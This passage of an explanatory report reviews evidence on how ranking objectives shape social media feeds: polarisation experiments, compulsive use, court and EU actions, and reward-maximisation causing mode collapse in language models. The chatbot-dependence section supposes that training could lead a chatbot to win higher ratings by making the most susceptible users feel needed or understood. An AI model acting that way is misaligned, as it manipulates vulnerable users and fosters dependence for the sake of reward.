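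The episode is good evidence that a stated objective can differ greatly from the implemented one, but weaker evidence about the new formula's effects, because Facebook changed the formula for everyone while publishers were adapting.

A later attempt shows how engagement can limit which other objectives a company adopts. In early 2021 Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world", so it could rank them lower. The first version reduced objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook used a weaker version instead.

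### Twitter's ranking against two alternatives

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared different rankings for the same people at the same time. In February 2023, they collected two sets of Twitter posts for each of 806 users. One set was the top ten posts in the user's engagement-ranked feed, and the other was the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed, which is what a chronological feed would show. The users then answered questions about all the posts, in random order.

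The engagement-ranked posts expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average engagement-ranked post would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The engagement-ranked posts were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and users felt worse about the other side after reading them.

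Users slightly preferred the engagement-ranked set overall when asked whether they wanted to see more posts like the ones shown, but they valued its political posts less than those in the chronological set. Twitter's own tests had shown that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform, so the posts that kept people there were not always the ones they said they wanted.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten posts that each user had rated highest. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-ranked feed. However, almost all the improvement came from dropping posts by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A version that broke ties in favour of less hostile posts greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more posts from their own side.

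This experiment is a fairly clean test of changing a feed's objective, and it shows that the choice of objective considerably affects what the feed contains. It also shows that a more appealing objective can have drawbacks, although the third feed had only about twenty posts to draw on, half of them picked by the engagement ranking. The study can't show whether anyone's opinions changed for long, because people reported their feelings about each post straight after reading it.

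### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) looked for longer-lasting effects in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid X users in the United States to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had previously used the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The experiment therefore switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

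| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Up 0.14 standard deviations | No significant change |
| Views on policy and current events | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | No significant change |
| Party loyalty and affective polarisation | No significant change | No significant change |

Switching from a chronological to an algorithmic feed changed people's opinions on particular issues but not their affective polarisation, which is the gap between their warmth towards their own political side and towards the other. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Republicans and independents seem to account for these shifts, while Democrats'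 views hardly changed.

Gauthier and colleagues looked for an explanation in the content of the feeds. The algorithm showed somewhat more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, and more from political activists. News organisations supplied 11% of the algorithm's posts, compared with 27% in the chronological feed. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. Users who had the algorithm switched off kept following the accounts they already followed.

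A chronological feed applies the same rule to everyone, but what it shows depends on whom each person follows. At the end of the experiment, the researchers checked what people would see in their chronological feeds. Conservative accounts supplied 60% more of the posts for people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for people who had never switched to it. Two people with the same ranking rule can therefore see different politics because their feeds were ranked differently earlier. OpenAI's retired Nerdy reward similarly affected later models by leaving mentions of goblins in their training data.

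This makes a user's history part of the cause, which is evidence against the idea that the current objective alone determines what a feed does. The reason nothing changed after users switched off the algorithmic feed is less certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study were older, better educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but people who reject a default setting may also differ in ways that no survey measured.

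The direction of the shift is also hard to predict from an engagement objective, which doesn't distinguish between conservatives and liberals. The direction must have come from what people were posting and clicking on, or from other choices X had made. Russell's argument would also require that changing people's opinions helped the algorithm meet its objective, and the experiment doesn't show that.

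### Why Meta's experiments found no effect

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on a similar experiment during the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and colleagues moved a sample of consenting users to chronological feeds and reported the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Yet their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly over three months.

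Meta's other experiments that year, which removed reshared posts or showed people less content from like-minded sources, did not change attitudes either. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* quotes a summary of the surveys, which found no difference in views on immigration or COVID-19 restrictions, in trust in the media, or in belief that the election was legitimate. Participants were also no more or less likely to vote.

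In these experiments, the objective affected behaviour, but the change in behaviour seems not to have affected society. However, Gauthier and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers only tested switching the algorithm off. Switching off X's algorithm also had no effect on political attitudes, and users there kept following accounts that the algorithm had led them to. Facebook's users may have done the same.

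Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook’s and Instagram’s roles in the US 2020 election* raises two other problems. First, a chronological feed is a poor baseline unless readers know which posts were available to it. A feed made up only of friends' original posts, for example, would probably have performed very differently. Second, long-standing political attitudes rarely respond to short-term changes in a product.

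Replacing the whole ranking also changes many things at once. If untrustworthy posts make people more hostile and civil posts make them less hostile, a feed with more of both could leave their hostility unchanged.

### Changing one kind of content

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed the ranking of one kind of post on X and left the rest of the ranking in place. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds before they saw them. A language model identified political posts that had at least four of eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship.

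After three days with ordinary feeds, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. A week later, people who had seen fewer of the posts were 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a control group with an unchanged feed. People who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than their own control group. Surveys inside the feed also found changes in anger and sadness, but these changes had faded by the end.

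Most participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the margins of error were wide, so the true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could be anywhere from close to zero to 4 degrees. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that concerns about censorship had made the team careful not to remove any posts.

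### Five new rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test of this approach. They held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. A browser extension applied the five methods to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week, including a control group whose feeds it did not change.

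The first two rankings only reordered posts and comments. The first moved up those showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The second did the same and also moved down those containing insults or moral outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, such as one in which a well-known liberal expressed doubts about immigration. The fourth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both parties' supporters would value. The fifth added news from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

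The table gives each ranking's effect compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarisation (standard deviations) | Reported experience (standard deviations) | Minutes a day on Facebook | Minutes a day on X | Likes, comments and other actions a day, all platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
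| Constructive up, toxic down | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | +0.19 |
| Challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | +0.64* |
| Approval from both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | −0.55* |
| Add news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.08 |

On average, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small effect that an experiment with fewer people could easily have missed. The team's measure combined questions about warmth towards each party with questions about having friends in each. On the warmth questions alone, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level.

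The team compares this change with the long-run rise in American polarisation of about 0.6 points a year, so it would reverse around two and a half years of that rise. But the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties seems to have narrowed about as much because they cooled towards their own party as because they warmed towards the other.

The rankings also led people to report slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on average, mostly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the rankings needed more testing with users, or that news about the other side is unpleasant. Trust in other people rose a little. The team found no significant change in well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party, support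 for political violence, or beliefs about how much the other party supports it.

Four of the five rankings appeared to reduce time spent on Facebook and increase it on X, and the team does not know why. The paper's headline averages, 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.32 more on X, match the figures it gives for the two reordering methods alone, so the separate results are safer to rely on. Because the extension worked only on desktop computers, people in the study spent only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and three on X, so an extra half-minute on X is an increase of about 16%.

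These results suggest that the Meta experiments found no effect partly because of which changes they tested. The team thinks this is the most likely reason for the difference. This study and that of Piccardi and colleagues both chose posts for their expected effect on hostility and found small changes in the expected direction.

### Whether engagement settles the social effects

The ranking that added news barely changed the number of likes, comments and other actions, with 0.08 fewer a day out of about six. Yet people who used it became less polarised than people with ordinary feeds. Piccardi and colleagues also found changes in warmth towards the other party without a significant change in engagement. So two feeds can have about the same engagement but affect their users differently.

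It is harder to say what would happen if a platform maximised engagement, because experiments of this size can miss differences that a company with much more data would detect. Given the margin of error, adding news may have reduced users' actions by as much as 6%. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people who saw fewer hostile posts "favourited" 4.15% of posts, against 4.96% in the control group. That difference could be due to chance, but if real, it is a fall of about a sixth. A company that tests its rankings on millions of users would detect a loss that size and probably restore the hostile posts.

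Real platforms don't seem to have fully maximised their objectives. An outside team was able to increase the time people spend on X on desktop, which should not have been possible if X's ranking had already maximised it. X may be maximising something else, however. Stray, Baker and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume a platform has already found the best available trade-off between its business and the public good.

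The stereotype-challenging posts raised the number of likes, comments and other actions by about 11%, but people reported worse experiences. Higher engagement can therefore accompany a lower opinion of the platform, as it did with the political posts in Milli and colleagues' audit. Research on compulsive use examines whether people keep using apps in ways they regret.

### A simulated platform

If engagement ranking caused all of a feed's harms, a platform without it should not have them. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested this in *Can We Fix Social Media?* with 500 simulated users. Each user had a profile drawn from a survey of American voters, and a language model decided what they posted and reposted and whom they followed.

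Three familiar problems appeared. About 92% of the accounts that partisan users followed were on their own side. A tenth of the users had 75–80% of all the followers. More extreme users attracted slightly more followers and reposts than moderate ones.

Larooij and Törnberg say this happens without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation, but their basic set-up includes a simple form of engagement ranking. Five of the ten posts each user saw came from accounts the user did not follow, and the program favoured posts with many reposts. A variant that instead showed the newest posts from accounts the user did not follow is a better test of their claim.

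In that variant, attention was spread much more evenly. The most popular user had 56 followers on average, down from 203. But users followed their own side as much as before, and the link between extreme views and influence grew stronger. So engagement ranking explained much of the inequality in attention in the simulation, but not the political separation or the advantage of extreme users.

Larooij and Törnberg blame a loop between reposting and following. People repost what provokes them. Their followers then see the original author and may follow that person, which determines what they see next. Changing the ranking leaves most of that loop in place. None of the six remedies they tried solved all three problems. Favouring constructive posts connected the two sides most, but it concentrated attention on fewer posts.

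The study's weak point is its simulated users, because the language model may have learned how partisans behave from text that people wrote on engagement-ranked platforms. If so, the simulation would reproduce effects of the ranking it was supposed to exclude. Two other language models produced similar patterns, but they could share the same bias. Larooij and Törnberg present their results as a starting point for further research and note that checking such simulations against reality remains difficult.

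*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a simulation of 13,835 users that tested ways of getting people to engage with verified news. Moving news to the top of the feed worked best. The researchers could compare the simulation with a study of real people for one method, adding news posts. The effects were in the same direction and of similar size for a given number of added posts. This supports using simulated users to predict engagement with news, but it is weaker evidence that they can predict whom people will follow over thousands of steps or what people will come to believe.

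### What experiments on individuals miss

A randomised experiment compares people whose feeds changed with people whose feeds did not, and it works only if the change doesn't also affect the second group. Suppose a new ranking leads politicians to write angrier posts, and this makes everyone 5 points more hostile. The experiment would find no effect, because hostility rose equally in both groups. Narayanan argues that even a test lasting years would miss harms of this kind, because damage to democracy affects everyone, including people who don't use the platform.

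As with A/B tests, an experiment on a few thousand readers gives the people who write posts little reason to change what they write. If years of engagement ranking have led them to write angrier posts, those posts also appear in chronological feeds. Milli and colleagues' comparison would then understate the ranking's effect, as would every other experiment that uses a chronological feed as its baseline.

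The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team expects its rankings to have larger effects if a platform adopts them for everyone. They would then also work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Less polarised users would share less polarising material with their friends, and journalists and politicians would have a reason to write more constructively. This is plausible, but Facebook also expected its 2018 formula to improve what people saw. If a score for constructiveness determines how many people see a post, some writers will look for ways to raise their scores without being constructive.

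Researchers cannot simply scale up the effect on one person to estimate the effect on a platform. In Narayanan's simulation of a post spreading through a network, making users 10% less likely to see the post barely reduced its reach, but making them 20% less likely to see it cut its reach tenfold.

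## Evidence on compulsive use of apps and feeds

An engagement score counts a minute that a user enjoys the same as one she spends wishing she could put the phone down. Compulsive use can therefore raise the score of a feed that maximises engagement. But habit, weak self-control, features such as autoplay and having friends who are all on the same app can also keep people scrolling, whatever the feed's objective.

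### Addiction, habit and self-control

Doctors diagnose an addiction by loss of control and serious harm rather than by hours of use. The World Health Organization, for example, defines gaming disorder as a pattern in which people can't control how much they play, put games ahead of other interests and daily activities, and keep playing despite the harm. The pattern must seriously impair their lives, normally for at least a year. Neither the WHO nor the American Psychiatric Association has a separate diagnosis for social media addiction.

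Economists often use "addiction" more loosely, for a mixture of habit and poor self-control. As Brookings' *Digital addiction* explains, habit formation means that using an app now makes a person use it more later. A self-control problem means that a person intends to cut down but fails to. The two can occur separately. Someone who checks the weather every morning has a habit but may have no wish to stop. Staying up all night with one television series a year, despite planning not to, shows a self-control problem but is hardly a habit.

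Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, psychologists who study habits, argue that talk of addiction exaggerates the problem. Their paper *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025) reports a survey of adult Instagram users in the United States. About 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood also found that people who thought of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it, so the label may make cutting down harder.

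These figures describe adults, whereas the best-known lawsuits concern children. Even 2% of a billion users would be 20 million people. Choosing the right term also matters less for judging an objective than for treating a patient. A feed that wasted half an hour of almost everybody's day would do a lot of harm even if it made few people ill.

### Users with two sets of preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of people who don't do what they want. Each user has an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective side, which weighs the next item against other uses of the time. The platform sees only engagement and can't tell which side produced it. In this model, even a company that cares only about its users' happiness can fail to serve them well if it treats what they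 do as evidence of what they want.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, each video lasts a minute, and a minute away from the app is worth 1 point to the reflective side. The feed's good videos are worth 2 points each, a net gain of 1. Once these run out, each further video is worth nothing, a net loss of 1. The reflective side would stop there, but after each video the impulsive side continues with probability *p*. On average the user watches *p*/(1 − *p*) more videos, which is 4 if *p* is 80%.

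| Feed | Good videos | Videos watched on impulse | Minutes | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 4 | 14 | +6 |
| More good videos | 20 | 4 | 24 | +16 |
| Harder to leave (*p* = 93%) | 10 | 14 | 24 | −4 |

Both changes lengthen the session from 14 minutes to 24, so a program that maximises minutes scores them equally, even though one adds 10 points to the user's evening and the other subtracts 10.

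Kleinberg and colleagues show that how higher engagement affects users depends on which features of the content the platform changes to increase it. On a lecture site, where few people keep watching on impulse, maximising viewing time may lead to better lectures. On a site of short clips that each leave the viewer wanting one more, the same objective may lead to clips that are harder to stop watching.

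The user can still protect herself if she decides on reflection, rather than on impulse, whether to open the app. In the example, she would delete it once she expected to watch more than 10 videos on impulse, because each session would then leave her worse off. As the feed becomes more tempting, sessions lengthen from 14 minutes to 20 and then drop to zero. The full model has the same pattern, so a company that made its feed slightly more tempting each month would see engagement rise steadily until users suddenly quit.

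The model assumes that people have two sides, but there is separate evidence for something similar. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009), Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman studied the records of an online DVD rental company. Customers kept documentaries and other highbrow films longer than popular ones. They had apparently ordered films they thought they should watch, then not felt like watching them.

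### Paying people to stop, and letting them set limits

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured habit and self-control separately in an experiment on American adults. They tracked how much time 1,933 people spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. Some participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during one three-week period (The Hamilton Project, *Digital addiction*, 2026). Others, also chosen at random, got a tool for setting a daily limit on each app, which they usually couldn't override immediately.

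The bonus cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, while it lasted. After it ended, the bonus group still spent 19 minutes a day less than the control group for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. This persistence is the evidence for habit. Participants had also known about the bonus for three weeks before it began, but they hardly cut down during that time. Anyone who understood their own habits would have started early to make the money easier to earn.

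People with perfect self-control would not need a tool to limit their app use. People who had the tool used the apps for 22 minutes a day less, or about 16%, even though they got no reward for setting limits.

Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or roughly three quarters of an hour out of an average of about two and a half hours a day. This is about twice the measured 16% effect of the limits. The model allows for people who underestimate their self-control problems and so set their limits too loosely, and for overuse that becomes habitual. These adjustments are reasonable, but the 31% depends on them and was not measured directly.

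The companies ranked their feeds in the same way for people with and without the tool, so a change of objective didn't cause the fall in use. The objective may still contribute to the remaining use, because people need more self-control when a feed is more tempting, and nobody in this experiment was given a less tempting feed.

### Turning off autoplay

Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (2025), Schaffner and colleagues tested the effect of disabling it for 76 Netflix subscribers in the United States. Without autoplay, people watched significantly less each day and their average session was significantly shorter. Netflix could still recommend the same shows, and viewers could still start another episode with a click.

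The two-preference model suggests why one click matters so much. When an episode ends, viewers have a moment to decide, based on their reflective preferences, whether to keep watching, and autoplay removes that moment.

The sample was small, at 76 people, and watching less does not necessarily mean less harm. Some of the reduction may have come from videos no longer playing while participants slept. Participants were split on whether autoplay's drawbacks outweighed its convenience.

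Autoplay is also partly connected to the objective. Companies test features as well as rankings, and a company that keeps whatever raises viewing time will tend to keep autoplay. The ranking program didn't choose autoplay, but the company may have chosen it to raise viewing time, which is also the program's objective.

### Dependence on chatbots

People can also come to depend on chatbots, even though chatbots have no feed to scroll. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran with 981 people. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

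People who chose to use the chatbot more ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they spent less time with other people. The revised version of the paper reported no significant effects of the assigned voice or type of conversation, although an early version had described some benefits of voice over text that faded with heavy use.

The trial's clearest result concerns how long participants talked to ChatGPT, which they decided for themselves. People who were becoming lonelier may have talked more because of it. There was also no group without a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall.

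It does show that people who had the same type of chatbot, from the same company, ended up in quite different states. None of the reward signals that OpenAI has described for GPT-4o, the model in ChatGPT at the time, measures minutes of use. A chatbot can still encourage dependence if people rate answers more highly when those answers make them feel needed or understood. Williams and colleagues' simulations suggest that training could lead a chatbot to give such answers mainly to the most susceptible users.

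### Using an app because everyone else does

Some people stay on an app they would rather be without because the people they know use it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this among college students who used TikTok and Instagram, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked each student how much money they would need to leave an app for four weeks while other students stayed, and how much it would be worth to them to have everyone at the university leave together. Real money was at stake, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

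| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment offered for everyone to leave, oneself included | $28 | $10 |

These averages come from the working-paper version of Bursztyn and colleagues (2023). The second row implies that the average user would be better off if TikTok vanished, although the first row alone would suggest that it was worth $59 a month to its users. Most of the $59 therefore compensates for being left out, which is unpleasant only because others are still on the app.

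A student can be trapped on an app because her friends use it, even if the app has no ranking objective. A messaging app with no feed could trap people in the same way, and switching Instagram to chronological order would not make her friends leave. The trap doesn't depend on a lack of self-control either, since staying is the best choice open to her. But a ranking that draws in more of her friends would make the app harder to leave, and an engagement score would count her presence as a success.

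The study covers students over a month, and people with less closely knit social lives may feel less pressure. But the study complicates a common argument in the platforms' favour. Scientific American (2026) mentions evidence that young people who use social media in moderation have higher well-being than those who don't use it. Moderate use may be good for them, or the non-users may be worse off because their friends make plans on an app they aren't on.

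### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google negligent over the design of Instagram and YouTube. Kaley, the 20-year-old plaintiff, started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. She told the court that she had withdrawn from friends and family and developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), the jury awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, and Meta is to pay 70%. Good Morning America reported that ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question.

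Her lawyers concentrated on infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. They had a legal reason to target these design features, because a 1996 law, Section 230, protects American platforms from liability for what their users post. Their choice therefore isn't evidence that design does more harm than content or ranking.

The companies pointed to abuse that Kaley had suffered at home and to her therapist's notes, which never mentioned social media as a factor. The jury could accept all of this and still find for her, because the question was whether the companies' negligence had been a "substantial factor" in her harm, a test that can be met even when there were other causes. This test is close to the several-causes claim, and it did not require the jurors to say how much of the harm came from the way the apps ranked posts and videos.

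Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asked in testimony why people would "keep using the product" if they weren't having a good experience. The research suggests at least two reasons: they may be unable to stop when they want to, or their friends may still be using it.

The verdict is not final. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused both companies a new trial in June and that both filed appeals in July. Even if the verdict stands, it requires the companies to pay money but not to change their apps. It matters in practice because roughly 2,000 similar cases were pending when the jury decided.

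### Meta's settlement with the states

In August 2026 Meta settled claims by about four dozen American states that it had harmed minors. The agreement came in the second week of a trial in which four of the states sought roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. As a result, no jury decided whether the claims were true.

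A federal judge signed a settlement on 26 August that requires Meta to cut teenagers off after two hours a day, lock them out overnight, hide like counts by default and pay up to $17.2 billion over ten years (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, 2026). Meta has six months from the settlement, until about the end of February 2027, to make the changes, so nobody can measure their full effect yet.

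*AG Campbell reaches landmark settlement with Meta*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, lists further changes for teenagers. The apps will interrupt them after 15 minutes of continuous use and again after 60 and 90 minutes in total. Meta will also silence notifications during school hours and remove filters that mimic cosmetic surgery. Prompts will offer teenagers the option to turn off autoplay and the personalised feed. The office describes this feed as choosing content by predicting what will keep a user on the platform.

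Of these measures, only the offer to turn off the personalised feed directly changes a ranking objective, and only for teenagers who accept it. The two-hour limit keeps the objective but caps the time a teenager can spend on the feed, like the cap on the recommender that left the rest of a viewer's week undetermined. For a teenager who would otherwise spend five hours a day on Instagram, the cap may matter far more than any change to the ranking. A teenager who spends 90 minutes a day will see the same feed as before, with more interruptions.

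PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* reports that the states will receive about 30% of the money, some $5.3 billion, only if YouTube and TikTok meet certain conditions. These include adopting similar features, such as a one-hour daily limit and a night-time block. The conditions protect Meta from losing teenagers to its competitors. They may also help the teenagers, because someone who has to log off at night misses less if her friends have to log off too.

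### The European case against TikTok

The European Commission has gone further towards challenging an objective, though it began with features. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published in February, named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. It said that a constant supply of new videos shifts users' brains into "autopilot mode", and that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it.

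TikTok already offered tools for managing screen time, but the Commission thought them too easy to dismiss. The American experiment with limits gives some support to this criticism, since the limits that reduced use were ones people usually couldn't override straight away. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok rejected the Commission's findings as "categorically false".

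After further findings in July on the protection of minors, the European Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* on 6 November. It objected that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

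The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time when it recommends videos and to give more weight to what users explicitly say they want (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). In the two-preference model, this would move the objective away from users' impulsive preferences and towards their reflective ones. In Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter, ranking posts by what users said they wanted made the feed less angry, which suggests that such a change can alter a feed considerably.

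Ranking by stated preferences may do less for the people the Commission is most worried about. A girl with an eating disorder may search for weight-loss videos, follow the people who make them and say that she wants more. Her stated preferences would then produce much the same feed as her viewing time. Protecting her would require a score that penalises the feed for showing some videos even when she asks for them, or a rule that limits how many such videos the feed can show in a row.

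TikTok calls the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate". They are preliminary, and TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of the company's annual revenue. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the alleged breaches are failures to assess risks properly and to reduce them effectively. Even a final decision against TikTok would therefore not measure how many users its feed had hurt.

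| Measure | Where it comes from | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop relying on viewing time | Proposed for TikTok | Objective |
| More weight on explicit preferences | Proposed for TikTok | Objective |
| Option to turn off the personalised feed | Meta settlement | Objective, for those who choose it |
| Disable infinite scroll over time | Proposed for TikTok | Interface |
| Option to turn off autoplay | Meta settlement | Interface, for those who choose it |
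| Silent notifications in school hours | Meta settlement | Interface |
| Hidden like counts | Meta settlement | What users see of other people's reactions |
| Daily limit and overnight lock | Meta settlement | Time available to the feed |

### How much each cause explains

The causes of compulsive use interact, so the harm cannot be divided into a percentage for each. A hypothetical teenager might watch 60 unwanted minutes a day with both autoplay and an engagement-ranked feed, 20 with only one of them, and none without either. Turning off autoplay alone would cut her unwanted viewing by 40 minutes, and so would changing the ranking alone. Those reductions add up to 80 minutes, which is more than the 60 she watches.

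Self-control problems account for an estimated 31% of use, which is the best estimate for any of the causes. But this is a share of minutes rather than of harm, and it would probably be smaller if the feeds were less tempting. The Netflix experiment is good evidence that the interface affects viewing, but it provides little evidence about well-being. Other people's use can do harm even without the other causes, and among the students it was enough to turn the apps' apparent benefit into a loss.

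The evidence on the objective is less direct. When Meta moved people to chronological feeds in 2020, they spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, so engagement ranking seems to produce a good part of the use. We don't know how many of the extra minutes spent under engagement ranking people regretted. To find out, a platform could change the ranking and autoplay separately for random groups of users, then ask them a day later which minutes they were glad to have spent.

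The objective may matter most for how companies respond to the other causes of compulsive use, such as autoplay, weak self-control and absent friends. Facebook weakened its "bad for the world" model when people began opening the app less often, and a company that judges features by engagement would have the same reason to reject an effective time limit. Each of these causes can keep people on an app for longer than they later wish, but a company that measures success in minutes will record the extra time as a gain until someone makes it change the measure.

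## Evidence on reduced variety in what AI systems and people produce

Suppose a thousand students ask chatbots for a metaphor about time, and most of their essays compare it to a river. One chatbot may be repeating itself, different companies' chatbots may be giving similar answers, or the students may be choosing the river from varied suggestions. Any of these can happen without the others. If one chatbot always answers "river" and another always answers "thief", each is repetitive but their answers differ. If both use the same fifty metaphors equally often, neither repeats itself much, but a student gains no variety by switching. Students who rewrite the suggestions may hand in different essays, however similar the suggestions were.

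### Why maximising reward never requires variety

A model's expected reward is the average reward of its answers, weighted by how often it gives them. An average can't exceed the highest value in it, so a model that always gives the best answer does at least as well as one that mixes several. If several answers tie for best, every mix of them does equally well, as with the fifty poems that a reward model scored alike. Maximising expected reward therefore never requires variety, and it rules variety out whenever one answer scores even slightly better than the rest. The result can be mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers when many would be acceptable.

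The KL penalty, which ties a model to a reference model, changes the calculation. Write π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability of giving answer y, R(y) for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. The best policy is then

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Dividing one answer's probability by another's removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β).

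Suppose the reference model compares time to a river 80% of the time and to a thief 20% of the time, a ratio of 4:1. If both metaphors earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio stays at 4:1, whatever the penalty's strength. If "thief" earns 0.1 more and β is 0.01, the exponential is about 22,000, and "thief" becomes about 5,500 times as likely as "river".

| Penalty strength (β) | What a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by | Final share of "thief" |
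|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 99.98% |

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes that common training settings specify a target with little variety, so even a perfect optimiser would produce a repetitive model. GX-Chen and colleagues counter this with a small change to the rewards, raising them for good answers that the reference model rarely gives until the increase cancels the reference model's preference. With β at 0.01 and tied rewards, "thief" would need only about 0.014 extra reward to become as common as "river". The change increased variety without lowering quality in their experiments with language models and models that design molecules.

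*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer the reference model might give keeps some probability above zero. The proof is correct, but it doesn't contradict the findings above, because users can't tell a metaphor that appears once in 5,500 answers from one that never appears.

### Whether the objective causes collapse or permits it

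Many models now learn from problems where a program marks each answer right or wrong. All correct answers earn the same reward, yet models still settle on one of them, and two 2026 papers give conflicting explanations for this.

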